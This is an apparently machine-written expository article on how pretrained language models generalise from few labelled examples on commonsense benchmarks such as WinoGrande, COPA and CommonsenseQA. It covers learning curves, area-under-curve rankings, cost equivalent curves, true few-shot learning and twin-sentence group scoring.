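# Few-shot generalisation of pretrained language models on commonsense tasks, and its dependence on labelled data

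## What are commonsense tasks, and what does learning from few examples mean?

Commonsense knowledge consists of everyday facts about objects, people and events that adults share and seldom state. For example, a container must be bigger than its contents, and someone who has just spilled dinner on the floor will probably want to clean it up. Researchers test machines for this knowledge with commonsense tasks, which are mostly sets of multiple-choice questions that people find easy. Since about 2018, the machines tested have mostly been pretrained language models, which are neural networks that learn general language skills from large amounts of ordinary text before anyone trains them for a particular task. Researchers have usually adapted these models to a task using labelled examples, which are questions from the task paired with their correct answers. The number of examples has ranged from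 none to tens of thousands. Few-shot generalisation is the ability to answer new questions from the task well after seeing only a few labelled examples.

### One question and its twin

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large," most people understand "it" to mean the trophy without noticing any reasoning. Yet the answer depends on knowing that an object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, which the sentence doesn't say. Being too large can stop the trophy from fitting, but a suitcase can't be too large to hold it. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead. The two sentences have the same grammar and differ in one word, but their answers are different, so a solver that always picks the trophy or the first noun gets exactly one of them right.

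The pair belongs to the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a qualifying sentence as one that mentions two entities of the same kind and contains a pronoun or possessive that could refer to either. The solver has to say which entity it refers to, and replacing a special word in the sentence with another flips the answer. Levesque and his co-authors wanted special words that go equally well with both candidates (trophies and suitcases can both be small), so that statistics about which words occur together would not help. They called this property "Google-proof". A sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus "because it was going so fast" is not Google-proof, because racecars and speed go together in any large body of text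 and a solver can find the answer from that association alone.

Even a well-made commonsense question has a correct answer only in a loose sense. *CIKQA* (2022) describes common sense as a kind of preference, unlike the fixed facts in an encyclopedia. Some questions about physical tasks in *PIQA* (2019), by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, offer two methods that would both work. For example, the clocks in a house could be kept accurate by replacing them with digital ones or by posting people around the house to relay the time from a solar clock. The label marks the method that people find more sensible. Accuracy on a commonsense task therefore measures agreement with human judgement about what is plausible.

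### The main benchmarks

The original Winograd challenge has only 273 problems, all written by experts and reserved for testing. For *WINOGRANDE* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues had crowd workers write similar twin sentences on a much larger scale, with a blank in place of the pronoun. They released the training data in five sizes so others could measure how accuracy grows with the number of examples. COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is another small test from the period when experts wrote the problems. The solver reads a premise and picks the more likely of two causes or two results.

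Two of the larger benchmarks were built from commonsense knowledge graphs, which store everyday facts as triples of subject, relation and object. ConceptNet has 32 million triples, such as (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). To build *CommonsenseQA* (2018), Talmor, Herzig and colleagues showed workers one ConceptNet concept, such as "river", and three others that share the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, the workers wrote a question that only that concept answers (for "bridge", where on a river can one watch water fall and stay dry?). Two more wrong options were added to make five choices. The second graph, ATOMIC, covers social life. It lists about 24,000 short events, such as one person paying for another's meal, with nine kinds of inference about each, including what the person intended, what they will want next and how others will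 react. For *SocialIQA* (2019), Sap, Rashkin and colleagues turned ATOMIC events into short stories with questions about motives, feelings and next steps.

The remaining benchmarks draw on other material. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenBookQA, whose questions combine an elementary science fact with ordinary knowledge. For example, a steel spoon lets more heat through than a pair of jeans because metal conducts heat and steel is a metal. PIQA questions give a practical goal and two solutions, which often differ by only a word or two. One asks whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a trash bag or into a tin can. In aNLI, from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), the solver reads the start and end of a story and chooses the better explanation of what happened between. In one story,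 Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves frustrated. The better explanation is that the shop had only corn tortillas, not that the cashier was rude, but the solver has to consider both observations together to see this. In *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the solver picks the right continuation of a video caption or how-to article over wrong endings written by a language model. CosmosQA, from *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), has questions about passages from personal blogs, and by the paper's count 93.8% of the questions need common sense.

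| Benchmark | What the solver chooses | Training examples | Chance | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Which of two entities a pronoun refers to | None | 50% | 92.1% or 96.5% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two entities fills a blank | 160, 640, 2,558, 10,234 or 40,938 | 50% | 94.0% |
| COPA | Likelier of two causes or results | No official set; usually 400 | 50% | 99.0% |
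| CommonsenseQA | One of five short answers | About 9,800 | 20% | 88.9% |
| OpenBookQA | One of four answers | 4,957 | 25% | About 92% |
| PIQA | Better of two solutions | Over 16,000 | 50% | 94.9% |
| aNLI | Better of two explanations | 17,801 story contexts | 50% | 91.4% |
| Social IQa | One of three answers | 33,410 | 33.3% | 84.4% |
| HellaSwag | One of four endings | Not stated separately; 70,000 questions in all | 25% | 95.6% |
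| CosmosQA | One of four answers | 25,262 | 25% | 94% |

COPA's 1,000 problems are split evenly between development and testing, and later studies use 400 of the development problems for training. The size given for CommonsenseQA is 80% of the 12,247 questions that Talmor and colleagues report, whereas *Beyond Language* (2020) and other later work count 12,102. Each aNLI context has on average about four plausible and nine implausible explanations, so one context can supply dozens of distinct questions. HellaSwag's total includes 20,000 questions for validation and testing. The CosmosQA count comes from *Commonsense Evidence Generation and Injection in Reading Comprehension* (2020).

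The human scores are imprecise. Most are majority votes, which cancel out individual mistakes, and some come from small samples. Talmor and colleagues gave each of 100 questions to five workers, which leaves a sampling error of about three points. The OpenBookQA score instead estimates how often a randomly chosen worker is right, minus a three-point safety margin. For the original Winograd problems, two studies' human scores differ by more than four points. When a model scores within a few points of the human score, the gap is too small to tell whether it has matched people.

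### Pretraining and the model families

Pretraining needs no labelled examples because the correct answers come from the text itself. The model predicts a hidden part of a passage, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the true text more probable. By repeating this over a large corpus, the model learns a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge, which is stored in its weights.

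The families differ in what they predict. OpenAI's GPT reads from left to right and predicts the next word. The first version, from 2018, had roughly 120 million weights and was trained on a collection of books. Google's BERT predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Its base version had 110 million weights and its large version 340 million, and both were trained on the same book collection plus English Wikipedia. Facebook's RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but trains longer on more data, and it usually scores higher at nearly the same size. On PIQA, Bisk and colleagues measured 77.1% for RoBERTa-large and 66.8% for BERT-large after identical fine-tuning, but they had filtered the dataset against BERT, which exaggerates the difference.

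T5, also from Google, learns to fill in missing stretches of text and treats every task as turning one text into another, so it can write out its answer to a multiple-choice question. It comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Unlike the others, the standard T5 had labelled examples from two general language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, mixed into its pretraining, as Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) point out in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*. A T5 model trained on 100 commonsense questions has therefore been trained on far more than 100 labelled examples in total.

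### Four ways of using a pretrained model

In one question in COPA's format, the premise is "The man broke his toe", and the solver must choose whether the cause was that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot.

In the zero-shot setting, the model gets no labelled examples of the task. The experimenter writes out both options as ordinary sentences, "The man broke his toe because he got a hole in his sock" and "The man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot", and takes the one the model rates as more probable. For a left-to-right model, a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Longer sentences tend to get lower products regardless of their meaning, so results depend on the scoring method. Elazar and colleagues use a variant for Winograd sentences that suits BERT-style models. They replace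 the pronoun with "the trophy", hide the last word, and check whether the model gives "large" a higher probability than "small".

In-context learning adds solved examples to the input text. The model might receive "The road was icy, so the car skidded. The boy was hungry because he had skipped lunch. The man broke his toe because". The experimenter then compares the probabilities of the two continuations. The model's weights don't change, so the examples affect only that input. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the method popular in 2020, using inputs with anywhere from zero to a few dozen examples.

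Fine-tuning with a new output layer changes the weights. For each option, the experimenter joins premise, question and option into one sequence and adds a special marker, at whose position the model produces a list of numbers $h$ that summarises the whole. A new layer converts $h$ into a score. In the version that Sap and colleagues use, the score is

$$l = W_2 \tanh(W_1 h + b_1)$$

and a softmax, $p_i = e^{l_i} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$, turns the scores of the options into probabilities. If the hammer scores 2 and the sock 0, the hammer gets a probability of 0.88. Training then adjusts the new layer and the rest of the model together so as to raise the probability of the correct option. The new layer starts with no knowledge of anything. For BERT-large, $h$ has 1,024 entries, so $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ together hold just over a million numbers, and COPA offers 400 examples from which to set them.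 Bisk and colleagues use a simpler layer with about a thousand.

Prompt-based fine-tuning also changes the weights, but without adding a new layer. It rewrites the question as a fill-in-the-blank text: "He got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot? The man broke his toe because ____." The model uses its word-predicting layer from pretraining to score each option as a filler for the blank, and training raises the score of the right one. So whatever the model learned about toes and hammers in pretraining affects its answer from the first example onwards.

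Researchers use "zero-shot" and "few-shot" inconsistently. Sakaguchi and colleagues call a RoBERTa model zero-shot on COPA when it has had no COPA labels, even though it has trained on more than 40,000 WinoGrande questions. Zellers and colleagues call questions "zero-shot" if they concern activities absent from the training set, although the model has already trained on HellaSwag questions about other activities. "Few-shot" is even looser, since some studies define it as a percentage of the full training set. Ten per cent is 3,341 examples for Social IQa but 40 for COPA, whose usual training set has 400.

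### Reporting bias and the hypothesis

Language models learn from text, but people rarely write down what everyone already knows, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Few texts, to use an example from Bisk and colleagues, warn against applying eyeshadow with a toothpick. The same bias affected their data collection. Workers asked to think up tasks and tools freely kept returning to forks, knives, hammers and drills, and hardly ever mentioned shower curtains or sidewalk chalk, so Bisk and colleagues had to prompt them with links to a do-it-yourself website. More text may not solve the problem. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (2018) argues that even corpora of billions of words are unlikely to cover common sense well, and that the facts they do contain may occur too rarely for a statistical model to learn.

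Talmor and colleagues in effect tested this. They searched the web for every CommonsenseQA question combined with each of its five options and collected 500 snippets of text per question. A reading-comprehension model trained with these snippets reached 32.0%, while BERT-large, fine-tuned without them, reached 55.9%. The reading-comprehension model was an older and weaker design, which explains part of the gap, but the snippets clearly did not give it the answers. However, Lourie and colleagues note that common sense does appear in text implicitly, and that language models learn much of it that way. For example, a story in which someone fetches a towel after a spill implies that towels can clean up spills without stating it. Models can therefore still learn commonsense knowledge from text, although reporting bias makes it harder.

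Zhou, Le Bras and Choi (2023), in *Commonsense Knowledge Transfer for Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretraining is good at teaching models linguistic and factual knowledge, which is visible on the surface of text, but poor at teaching commonsense knowledge, which mostly is not. They hypothesise that models therefore need a relatively large number of labelled examples to succeed at a task, and tend to overfit correlations peculiar to the task's data. On this view, a few labelled examples can show a model what the task is but cannot supply the knowledge needed to solve it. For the claim about overfitting, they cite a 2020 study by Tu and colleagues, which tested models on natural language inference and paraphrase detection rather than commonsense tasks.

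A model may instead need many labels because it has to train a new output layer or because the question format is unfamiliar, and extra knowledge would solve neither problem. A carelessly built dataset may also contain patterns that give away the answer, which a model could exploit regardless of how much it knew about the world. If Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis is right, putting commonsense knowledge into a model beforehand should reduce the number of labelled examples it needs, with the largest gains where labels are scarcest. The other explanations don't predict this. Zhou and colleagues' method draws the knowledge from COMET, a language model trained on a commonsense knowledge graph to generate new triples. For example, given "take a nap" and the relation "Causes", COMET can produce "have energy".

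## How is the effect of the number of labelled examples measured?

If Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis is right, injected knowledge helps most when labels are scarce. A single accuracy score covers only one training set of one size, so researchers test this by training fresh copies of a model on sets of different sizes and plotting a learning curve of accuracy against size. They can then compare two methods by comparing their curves. But the points on a curve are least reliable at the few-shot end, where the hypothesis predicts the largest benefit.

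### The WinoGrande learning curve

Each of WinoGrande's five training sets is about four times as large as the one before. When Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 160 examples, it scored 50.4% on the test questions, which is no better than guessing. It scored 58.6% with 640 examples, 67.6% with 2,558, 74.7% with 10,234 and 79.1% with all 40,938. They also plotted a more detailed curve using the development questions, which are labelled questions that researchers keep out of the training data and use to check and adjust their models. The curve rises from 59% at 800 examples to 79% at about 41,000.

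Going from 800 to 41,000 examples takes about 5.7 doublings, so RoBERTa gained roughly 3.5 points per doubling. At that rate, accuracy would fall to 50% at about 135 examples, which fits the chance-level score at 160. The gain per doubling wasn't constant, though. On the test questions, it was 4.1 points between the two smallest sets, then 4.5, then 3.6, and only 2.2 between the two largest.

Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that the models of the time would need over 118,000 examples to match the human score of 94%. They don't show the calculation, and the figure looks far too low. It is only one and a half doublings above 41,000, which would bring RoBERTa to about 84% at 3.5 points per doubling. Reaching 94% at that rate would take nearly 800,000 examples, or about 4.5 million at the slower rate of the last step. Even if the curve stopped flattening and each new example added as much accuracy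 as the average one between 10,234 and 40,938, RoBERTa would need about 145,000. "Over 118,000" may be true as a lower bound, but it makes human-level accuracy seem much closer than the curve suggests.

In practice, WinoGrande scores rose because the models changed. *UnifiedQA* (2020) reports 90.3% for a T5 model fine-tuned on 10,234 WinoGrande examples. The same model scored 86.4% with 2,558 examples, well above RoBERTa's score with all 40,938. A learning curve can therefore predict how more data would affect one model's score, but not how much data the task requires.

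### Ranking models by area

The WinoGrande leaderboard doesn't accept predictions from a single model. The instructions from Sakaguchi and colleagues ask for five predictions per test question, one from a model fine-tuned on each training size. The leaderboard then ranks entries by the area under the learning curve, or AUC. If $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the accuracies from the smallest training set to the largest, the following formula reproduces the published areas to within rounding:

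$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{a_1}{2} + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + \frac{a_5}{2}\right)$$

The area under the curve is the curve's average height when each fourfold increase in data takes up the same width, as on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the interval between the two largest training sets would take up three quarters of the width, so accuracy with a few hundred examples would hardly affect the area. A model that always guesses gets an area of 50.

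The table below gives the accuracies of several entries in per cent. For one entry, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion weights separately on each training set size, as reported in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*. BART is a Facebook model that, like T5, takes one text as input and produces another. The UnifiedQA versions of BART and T5 were trained on other question-answering datasets before WinoGrande.

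| Model | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 | 40,938 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (Sakaguchi and colleagues) | 50.4 | 58.6 | 67.6 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 66.4 |
| RoBERTa (as listed in *UnifiedQA*) | 55.4 | 62.4 | 66.7 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 67.5 |
| BART | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.7 | 68.9 | 72.0 | 62.4 |
| UnifiedQA-BART | 56.0 | 59.5 | 61.6 | 68.6 | 73.3 | 63.6 |
| T5, 3 billion weights (Lin and colleagues) | 68.3 | 70.5 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 84.6 | 76.7 |
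| T5, 11 billion weights | 75.6 | 79.8 | 86.4 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| UnifiedQA-T5, 11 billion weights | 78.8 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 | 85.7 |

In the last two rows, plain T5 beats UnifiedQA-T5 by 0.8 points with the full training set but trails it by 3.2 points with 160 examples. Ranking by the full-set score would therefore put plain T5 first, whereas ranking by the area puts UnifiedQA-T5 first because it does better with little data. Plain T5 is still the better choice for someone who already has 10,000 labelled examples.

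However, the area is a weak measure of few-shot ability. The smallest training set, with 160 examples, carries one eighth of the weight, so a method that gained 8 points there and nothing elsewhere would raise its area by one point, the same as a method that gained one point at every size. The area also doesn't show how many labels a method saves, which matters more to anyone paying for them.

### Cost equivalent curves

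Lourie and colleagues proposed a plot that measures the saving directly. For each number of examples that a baseline might use, a cost equivalent curve shows how many a new method needs to reach the same accuracy. The construction has four steps:

1. Train the baseline and the new method on several training-set sizes and record the accuracy of each.
2. Fit each set of results with a curve that never falls as the number of examples grows. The technique is called isotonic regression. Where a larger training set gave a lower score than a smaller one, it replaces both scores with their average.
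3. Pick a number of examples $n$ and read the baseline's accuracy at $n$ from its fitted curve.
4. Find the number of examples at which the new method's fitted curve reaches that accuracy, and plot it against $n$.

If $\hat{f}_c$ is the fitted curve of the baseline (the control) and $\hat{f}_t$ that of the new method (the treatment), the cost equivalent curve is

$$\hat{g}(n) = \hat{f}_t^{-1}\big(\hat{f}_c(n)\big)$$

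The new method saves labels where $\hat{g}(n)$ is less than $n$. For example, Lourie and colleagues found that a model trained jointly on CommonsenseQA and six other commonsense benchmarks needed about 5,000 CommonsenseQA examples to match a baseline with about 10,000.

BART and UnifiedQA-BART are a simple example, because both models' scores already rise at every step and the second stage leaves them unchanged. BART scores 57.8% with 640 examples. UnifiedQA-BART scores 56.0% with 160 examples and 59.5% with 640, so by linear interpolation it would need about 410 to match BART's 57.8%. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

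| Examples BART uses | BART's accuracy | Examples UnifiedQA-BART needs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 54.2% | Fewer than 160 |
| 640 | 57.8% | About 410 |
| 2,558 | 59.7% | About 820 |
| 10,234 | 68.9% | About 12,200 |
| 40,938 | 72.0% | About 32,400 |

To match BART trained on 2,558 examples, UnifiedQA-BART appears to need two thirds fewer labels, but to match BART trained on 10,234 it appears to need more. Both results are uncertain. The second rests on a difference of 0.3 points, or about five of the 1,767 test questions. The first falls on a flat part of the curve, where a small change in accuracy corresponds to a large change in the number of examples. If BART had scored one point higher with 2,558 examples, UnifiedQA-BART would have needed about 1,740 to match it, and if BART had scored one point lower, about 530. The table also omits the labels from other datasets used to train UnifiedQA-BART,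 because Lourie and colleagues count only training examples from the target dataset.

The method assumes that accuracy rises continuously and strictly with the number of examples, because otherwise the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. Lourie and colleagues justify this with earlier research on scaling, which found such a relationship for expected cross-entropy, a measure based on the probability a model gives to the right answer. Accuracies from individual experiments don't always follow this pattern. In their results, T5-large scored 31.0% on CosmosQA with 10 examples and 26.2% with 30. Isotonic regression turns both into 28.6%, and then every size from 10 to 30 matches that accuracy equally well. On WinoGrande the same model stayed between 50.1% and 52.9% from 4 examples to 280. When the baseline's curve is flat at chance level, the number of examples needed to match it means very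 little.

### Why few-shot scores vary

Some of the uncertainty in a score comes from the limited number of test questions. The labels of WinoGrande's test set aren't public, so many researchers report scores on the 1,267 development questions, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), which does the same. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on that set is about plus or minus 2.2 points. COPA's usual development set has only 100 questions, so at 85% accuracy the margin is about 7 points. The Winograd task in the SuperGLUE collection has 104 development problems, according to *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020). Two methods tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between their scores is usually more precise than either score. Even so, one answer on COPA changes the result by a point.

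Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Each point on Sakaguchi and colleagues' detailed curve is the best of ten seeds, selected and scored on the same development questions. If scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will average about three points above the mean. Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020) also kept the best of ten runs in *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, but they selected it on development questions and scored it on test questions, which removes most of this advantage.

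The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues generated synthetic training questions with a language model and raised RoBERTa's area under the learning curve on WinoGrande to 71.4. That is 5.0 points above the published RoBERTa result, but 3.9 points above the result they got when they trained RoBERTa themselves. On CommonsenseQA, their method scored 72.6%, 1.0 point above their own RoBERTa result and 0.5 points above the published one.

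The particular examples in a training set matter most when there are few of them. The two RoBERTa rows in the WinoGrande table differ by 5.0 points at 160 examples and 3.8 at 640, but by less than one point at each of the three larger sizes. These differences may not be due to chance alone, because the two entries may have used different training procedures as well as different seeds. Elazar and colleagues report spreads of only 0.5 to 1.9 points in ordinary accuracy at 100 and 500 examples, but most of their models were close to 50%, and a model that has learned nothing can score quite consistently.

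The quality of training examples can matter more than their number, even in large training sets. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered WinoGrande by removing questions that simple classifiers could answer from RoBERTa's internal representations. RoBERTa scored at chance level when they trained it on the 9,248 remaining training questions, but 74.7% when they trained it on the 10,234 questions of the second-largest standard training set. A learning curve therefore depends on how researchers selected the examples, which its horizontal axis doesn't show.

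The wording of a task and the rule for reading off the answer can also have large effects. Lin and colleagues had T5 label each of the two completed sentences "entailment" or "contradiction", and sometimes it gave both the same label. With no WinoGrande training examples, picking the first option in these cases gave 50.6% accuracy, while comparing the probabilities of the two labels gave 60.8% with the same model. Comparing probabilities still scored 6.1 points higher after 160 training examples, but only 1.4 points higher after 40,938. Changing the labels to "true" and "false" lowered the zero-shot score to 56.6% but made almost no difference at 160 examples. A method can therefore appear to learn better from few examples only because it uses a better rule for reading off the answer.

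*WinoWhat* collects scores for models from 2023 and 2024, including 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights and 87.5% for GPT-4. These scores are hard to compare because only GPT-4's is marked as few-shot, and the number of examples is not given. Each score is a single accuracy, so the results don't show how much the examples helped.

### Labels that nobody counts

Researchers also use labelled examples to make decisions about training. Lin and colleagues saved their model every 5,000 training steps and kept the version with the best score on WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions. Their smallest experiment therefore used 1,427 labelled questions, 160 for training and 1,267 for choosing a version. The chosen versions scored 3.5 points lower on the test questions than on the development questions with each of the two smallest training sets, but only 0.8 points lower with the full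 training set. The larger gaps are more likely to have arisen because selection favoured versions that happened to suit the development questions than because the test questions are harder in general. In Sakaguchi and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's development and test scores never differ by more than 1.1 points.

Lourie and colleagues' learning curves have the same weakness. Each point, even the points for 4 or 10 labelled examples, is the best development score across the training settings they tried, including several learning rates, and up to ten saved versions of the model for each setting.

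In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this "tuned" few-shot learning. They argue that it loses the practical advantage of needing few labels, because anyone with a large development set could train on it instead. On WinoGrande, for example, RoBERTa scores 50.4% with 160 training examples and would score about 64% with 1,427, an estimate interpolated between the published training-set sizes. Perez and colleagues reserve "true" few-shot learning for cases where the few given examples are the only labels from any task, and are used both to train the model and to make every decision about how to train it.

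They tested whether this is feasible by giving nine language models five solved examples and asking them to complete facts such as a person's birthplace. The models ranged from 82 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. For each of 41 kinds of fact there were about 12 candidate prompts on average, and the five examples had to decide between them. One selection method, cross-validation, puts four examples in the input and checks how much probability the model gives to the answer of the fifth, then repeats this with each example held out in turn. The other, based on minimum description length, reveals the examples one at a time and checks each answer given only the earlier ones. With $L$ as the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, the two scores for $N$ examples are

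$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} L(k \mid \text{all others}), \qquad \text{MDL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} L(k \mid 1, \ldots, k-1)$$

Lower scores are better. Perez and colleagues averaged both scores over all 120 possible orders of the five examples, so that the result wouldn't depend on a lucky order.

Both methods chose prompts that were on average 5 to 7 points worse than the best one, closing only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. For most model sizes it beat the average prompt only 56% of the time, and it had a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by 13%. Perez and colleagues then raised the number of examples to as many as 40 for the smaller models, but selection didn't consistently improve, and more computation didn't help either.

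These experiments concern encyclopedic facts. A second set gives direct evidence about commonsense tasks, because it covers eight tasks from SuperGLUE, including COPA and a version of the Winograd challenge. Perez and colleagues used 32 training examples with ADAPET, a prompt-based fine-tuning method that led the few-shot rankings at the time. They had to choose among 16 combinations of when to stop training and what fraction of words to hide in an additional word-prediction exercise. The table shows accuracy averaged over four different sets of 32 examples.

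| How the settings were chosen | COPA | Winograd (SuperGLUE) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the 16 | 76.8% | 77.2% |
| Average of the 16 | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| Minimum description length | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Cross-validation | 80.5% | 83.1% |
| Best of the 16 on the development set | 84.8% | 86.6% |

Choosing settings with 32 examples worked about as well as choosing them at random. The average setting's score also varied between training sets, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points on COPA and 2.7 on the Winograd task, so a three-point gain measured on one set of 32 examples could easily be luck. Across all eight tasks, ADAPET's average score fell from 77.2 with the best settings to 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation, below the published scores of two earlier methods that it had seemed to beat.

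However, the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of tuning. The top score comes from choosing the best of 16 settings on the same development questions used to measure its accuracy, and COPA has only about 100 of these, so some of the advantage would disappear on new questions. The comparison with randomly chosen settings doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that a few dozen labels can't reliably guide the choice of settings.

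Schick and Schütze (2022), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, reply that a model builder doesn't have to find the best prompt. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a separate model for each of several prompts, has all of them label unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on the combined labels. They tested it with 10 and 100 examples on three tasks: sorting news articles by topic, rating reviews and categorising questions. They wrote 23 prompts for each task and repeated everything with five training sets. PET beat even the best individual prompt. Four prompts were nearly as good as all 23, and adding nonsense prompts hardly lowered accuracy, even when they outnumbered the good ones. They also restarted any training run that failed visibly, for instance because the model gave the same answer for every input, which can be checked without extra labels.

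Schick and Schütze then entered PET in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and no additional public labels for tuning or testing. PET scored 69.6 on average, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans, and came close to the human score on seven of the tasks. This result is compatible with Perez and colleagues' finding that a few labels can't identify the best option, because combining the options can make it unnecessary to choose one.

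None of the tasks in the reply tests common sense, though. PET also learned from unlabelled texts, which on RAFT were the test questions without their answers. Schick and Schütze chose their prompt style after seeing results on the three earlier tasks, which had plenty of test labels. Perez and colleagues put learning that relies on labels from other tasks in a separate category. This approach is sensible when labels for the new task are scarce, but its results don't show how well a model can learn from 50 examples alone.

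### Percentages and counts

The same percentage can stand for very different numbers of examples. Ten percent of the training set is 40 examples for COPA, 974 for CommonsenseQA (of the 9,741 that Lourie and colleagues used), and about 4,000 for the released version of HellaSwag, which has 39,905 training examples. Conversely, 32 examples are 8% of COPA's training set and 0.3% of CommonsenseQA's.

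A study that reports "10% of the data" on both COPA and CommonsenseQA is testing two different situations, because a tenth of COPA is only 40 examples. On CommonsenseQA, T5-large scored 63.2% with 865 examples, slightly less than a tenth of the data, and 72.0% with all of the data. It scored 45.6% with 30 examples and 53.6% with 91, so it would probably have scored near 50% with 40. "Low-resource" is similarly vague. Yang and colleagues created a low-resource setting by cutting HellaSwag to 2,000 training examples, five times as many as COPA has in total.

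Counts are more informative, but the same number of examples can help more on one task than on another. After training on 280 examples, T5-large scored 58.3% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, but only 52.7% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. The unit being counted can also vary. Lin and colleagues turned each WinoGrande question into two training texts, one for each option, so their 160 examples became 320 texts.

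### A checklist for reported gains

These questions help in judging a claim that some method improves few-shot accuracy. The first draws on the recommendations of Perez and colleagues.

- How many labels from the task did the researchers use in total, including those for choosing prompts, settings and the moment to stop training?
- Did the model train on labelled examples from other tasks beforehand?
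- Did the researchers train the baseline themselves, with as many seeds and as much tuning as the new method?
- Is the score an average over several training sets and seeds, or the best run?
- Is the gain larger than the margin of error for that number of test questions?
- Was the baseline above chance at that training size?
- How many labelled examples would the baseline need to make up the difference, and does the gain survive at larger training sizes?

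## Do labelled examples teach common sense or only the form of the task?

A learning curve doesn't show what a model learned from its labelled examples, and researchers hold two views on this. The first is that pretraining supplies the commonsense knowledge and the labels teach only the form of the task, such as what the questions look like and what counts as an answer. If so, a few dozen examples should improve performance a lot, and injecting more knowledge should add little. The second is that the labels themselves supply much of the knowledge, in which case a training set should help mainly with the facts it covers.

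### Scoring twin sentences together

Elazar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, not pretraining, produced most of the apparent progress on Winograd problems. Their first objection concerns the scoring. Ordinary accuracy gives half the credit to a model that always picks the trophy. Group scoring gives a set of minimally changed questions the score of its worst member:

$$\text{groupScore}(x_i) = \min_j f(x_{ij})$$

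Here $x_{ij}$ is question $j$ in group $i$, and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A pair of twins therefore earns a point only if the model gets both right. A model that guesses independently on each sentence gets 25% of pairs right.

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande. On the original Winograd problems, the model answered 89.71% of the sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 79.41% of the pairs. On the WinoGrande development questions that have a twin, it scored 71.49% by sentence and 58.45% by pair. Its accuracy on all the development questions was 78.3%, so the questions without a twin must be easier, perhaps because they contain shortcuts.

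Large language models show a similar gap when questions are reworded without changing the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives credit for a question only when a model answers every paraphrase of it correctly. Scores under this rule are consistently lower than ordinary accuracy, even for strong models.

### Removing the information needed to answer

Elazar and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned model on sentences cut so that nobody should be able to solve them. The no-candidate baseline deletes both entities from the text, which leaves "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The partial-sentence baseline keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, so a score well above chance suggests that it is using a shortcut. The table gives the percentage of pairs it solved.

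| Test set | Full sentence | No candidates | Partial sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 79.41 | 40.35 | 33.88 |
| Winograd without associative sentences | 79.09 | 34.41 | 25.00 |
| WinoGrande | 58.45 | 31.05 | 22.34 |

The second row leaves out 37 sentences that people in an earlier study judged solvable by simple association, like the racecar example. Removing them lowers the damaged-sentence scores but hardly changes the full-sentence score. WinoGrande has fewer shortcuts by this measure, and its partial sentences give the model no advantage.

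The model solved the trophy and suitcase pair under both baselines, although neither half is associative. Memorisation is a likely reason. The sentence is the standard example in press coverage of the challenge, and Elazar and colleagues found it on two web pages in the crawl that RoBERTa's training data came from.

### What the models can do without labels

To separate pretraining from fine-tuning, Elazar and colleagues tested models with no labelled examples, using the hidden-word method described earlier. They hid the word that differs between the twins rather than the entity, because models split many names into pieces. "Suitcase" may become "suit" and "case", so the number of blanks would reveal the answer. As a check, they trained RoBERTa-large on both versions of the task. It solved 64.97% of pairs in the hidden-word version and 55.93% in the original, so the hidden-word version is,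 if anything, easier.

The next table shows the percentage of pairs solved without any labels. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer.

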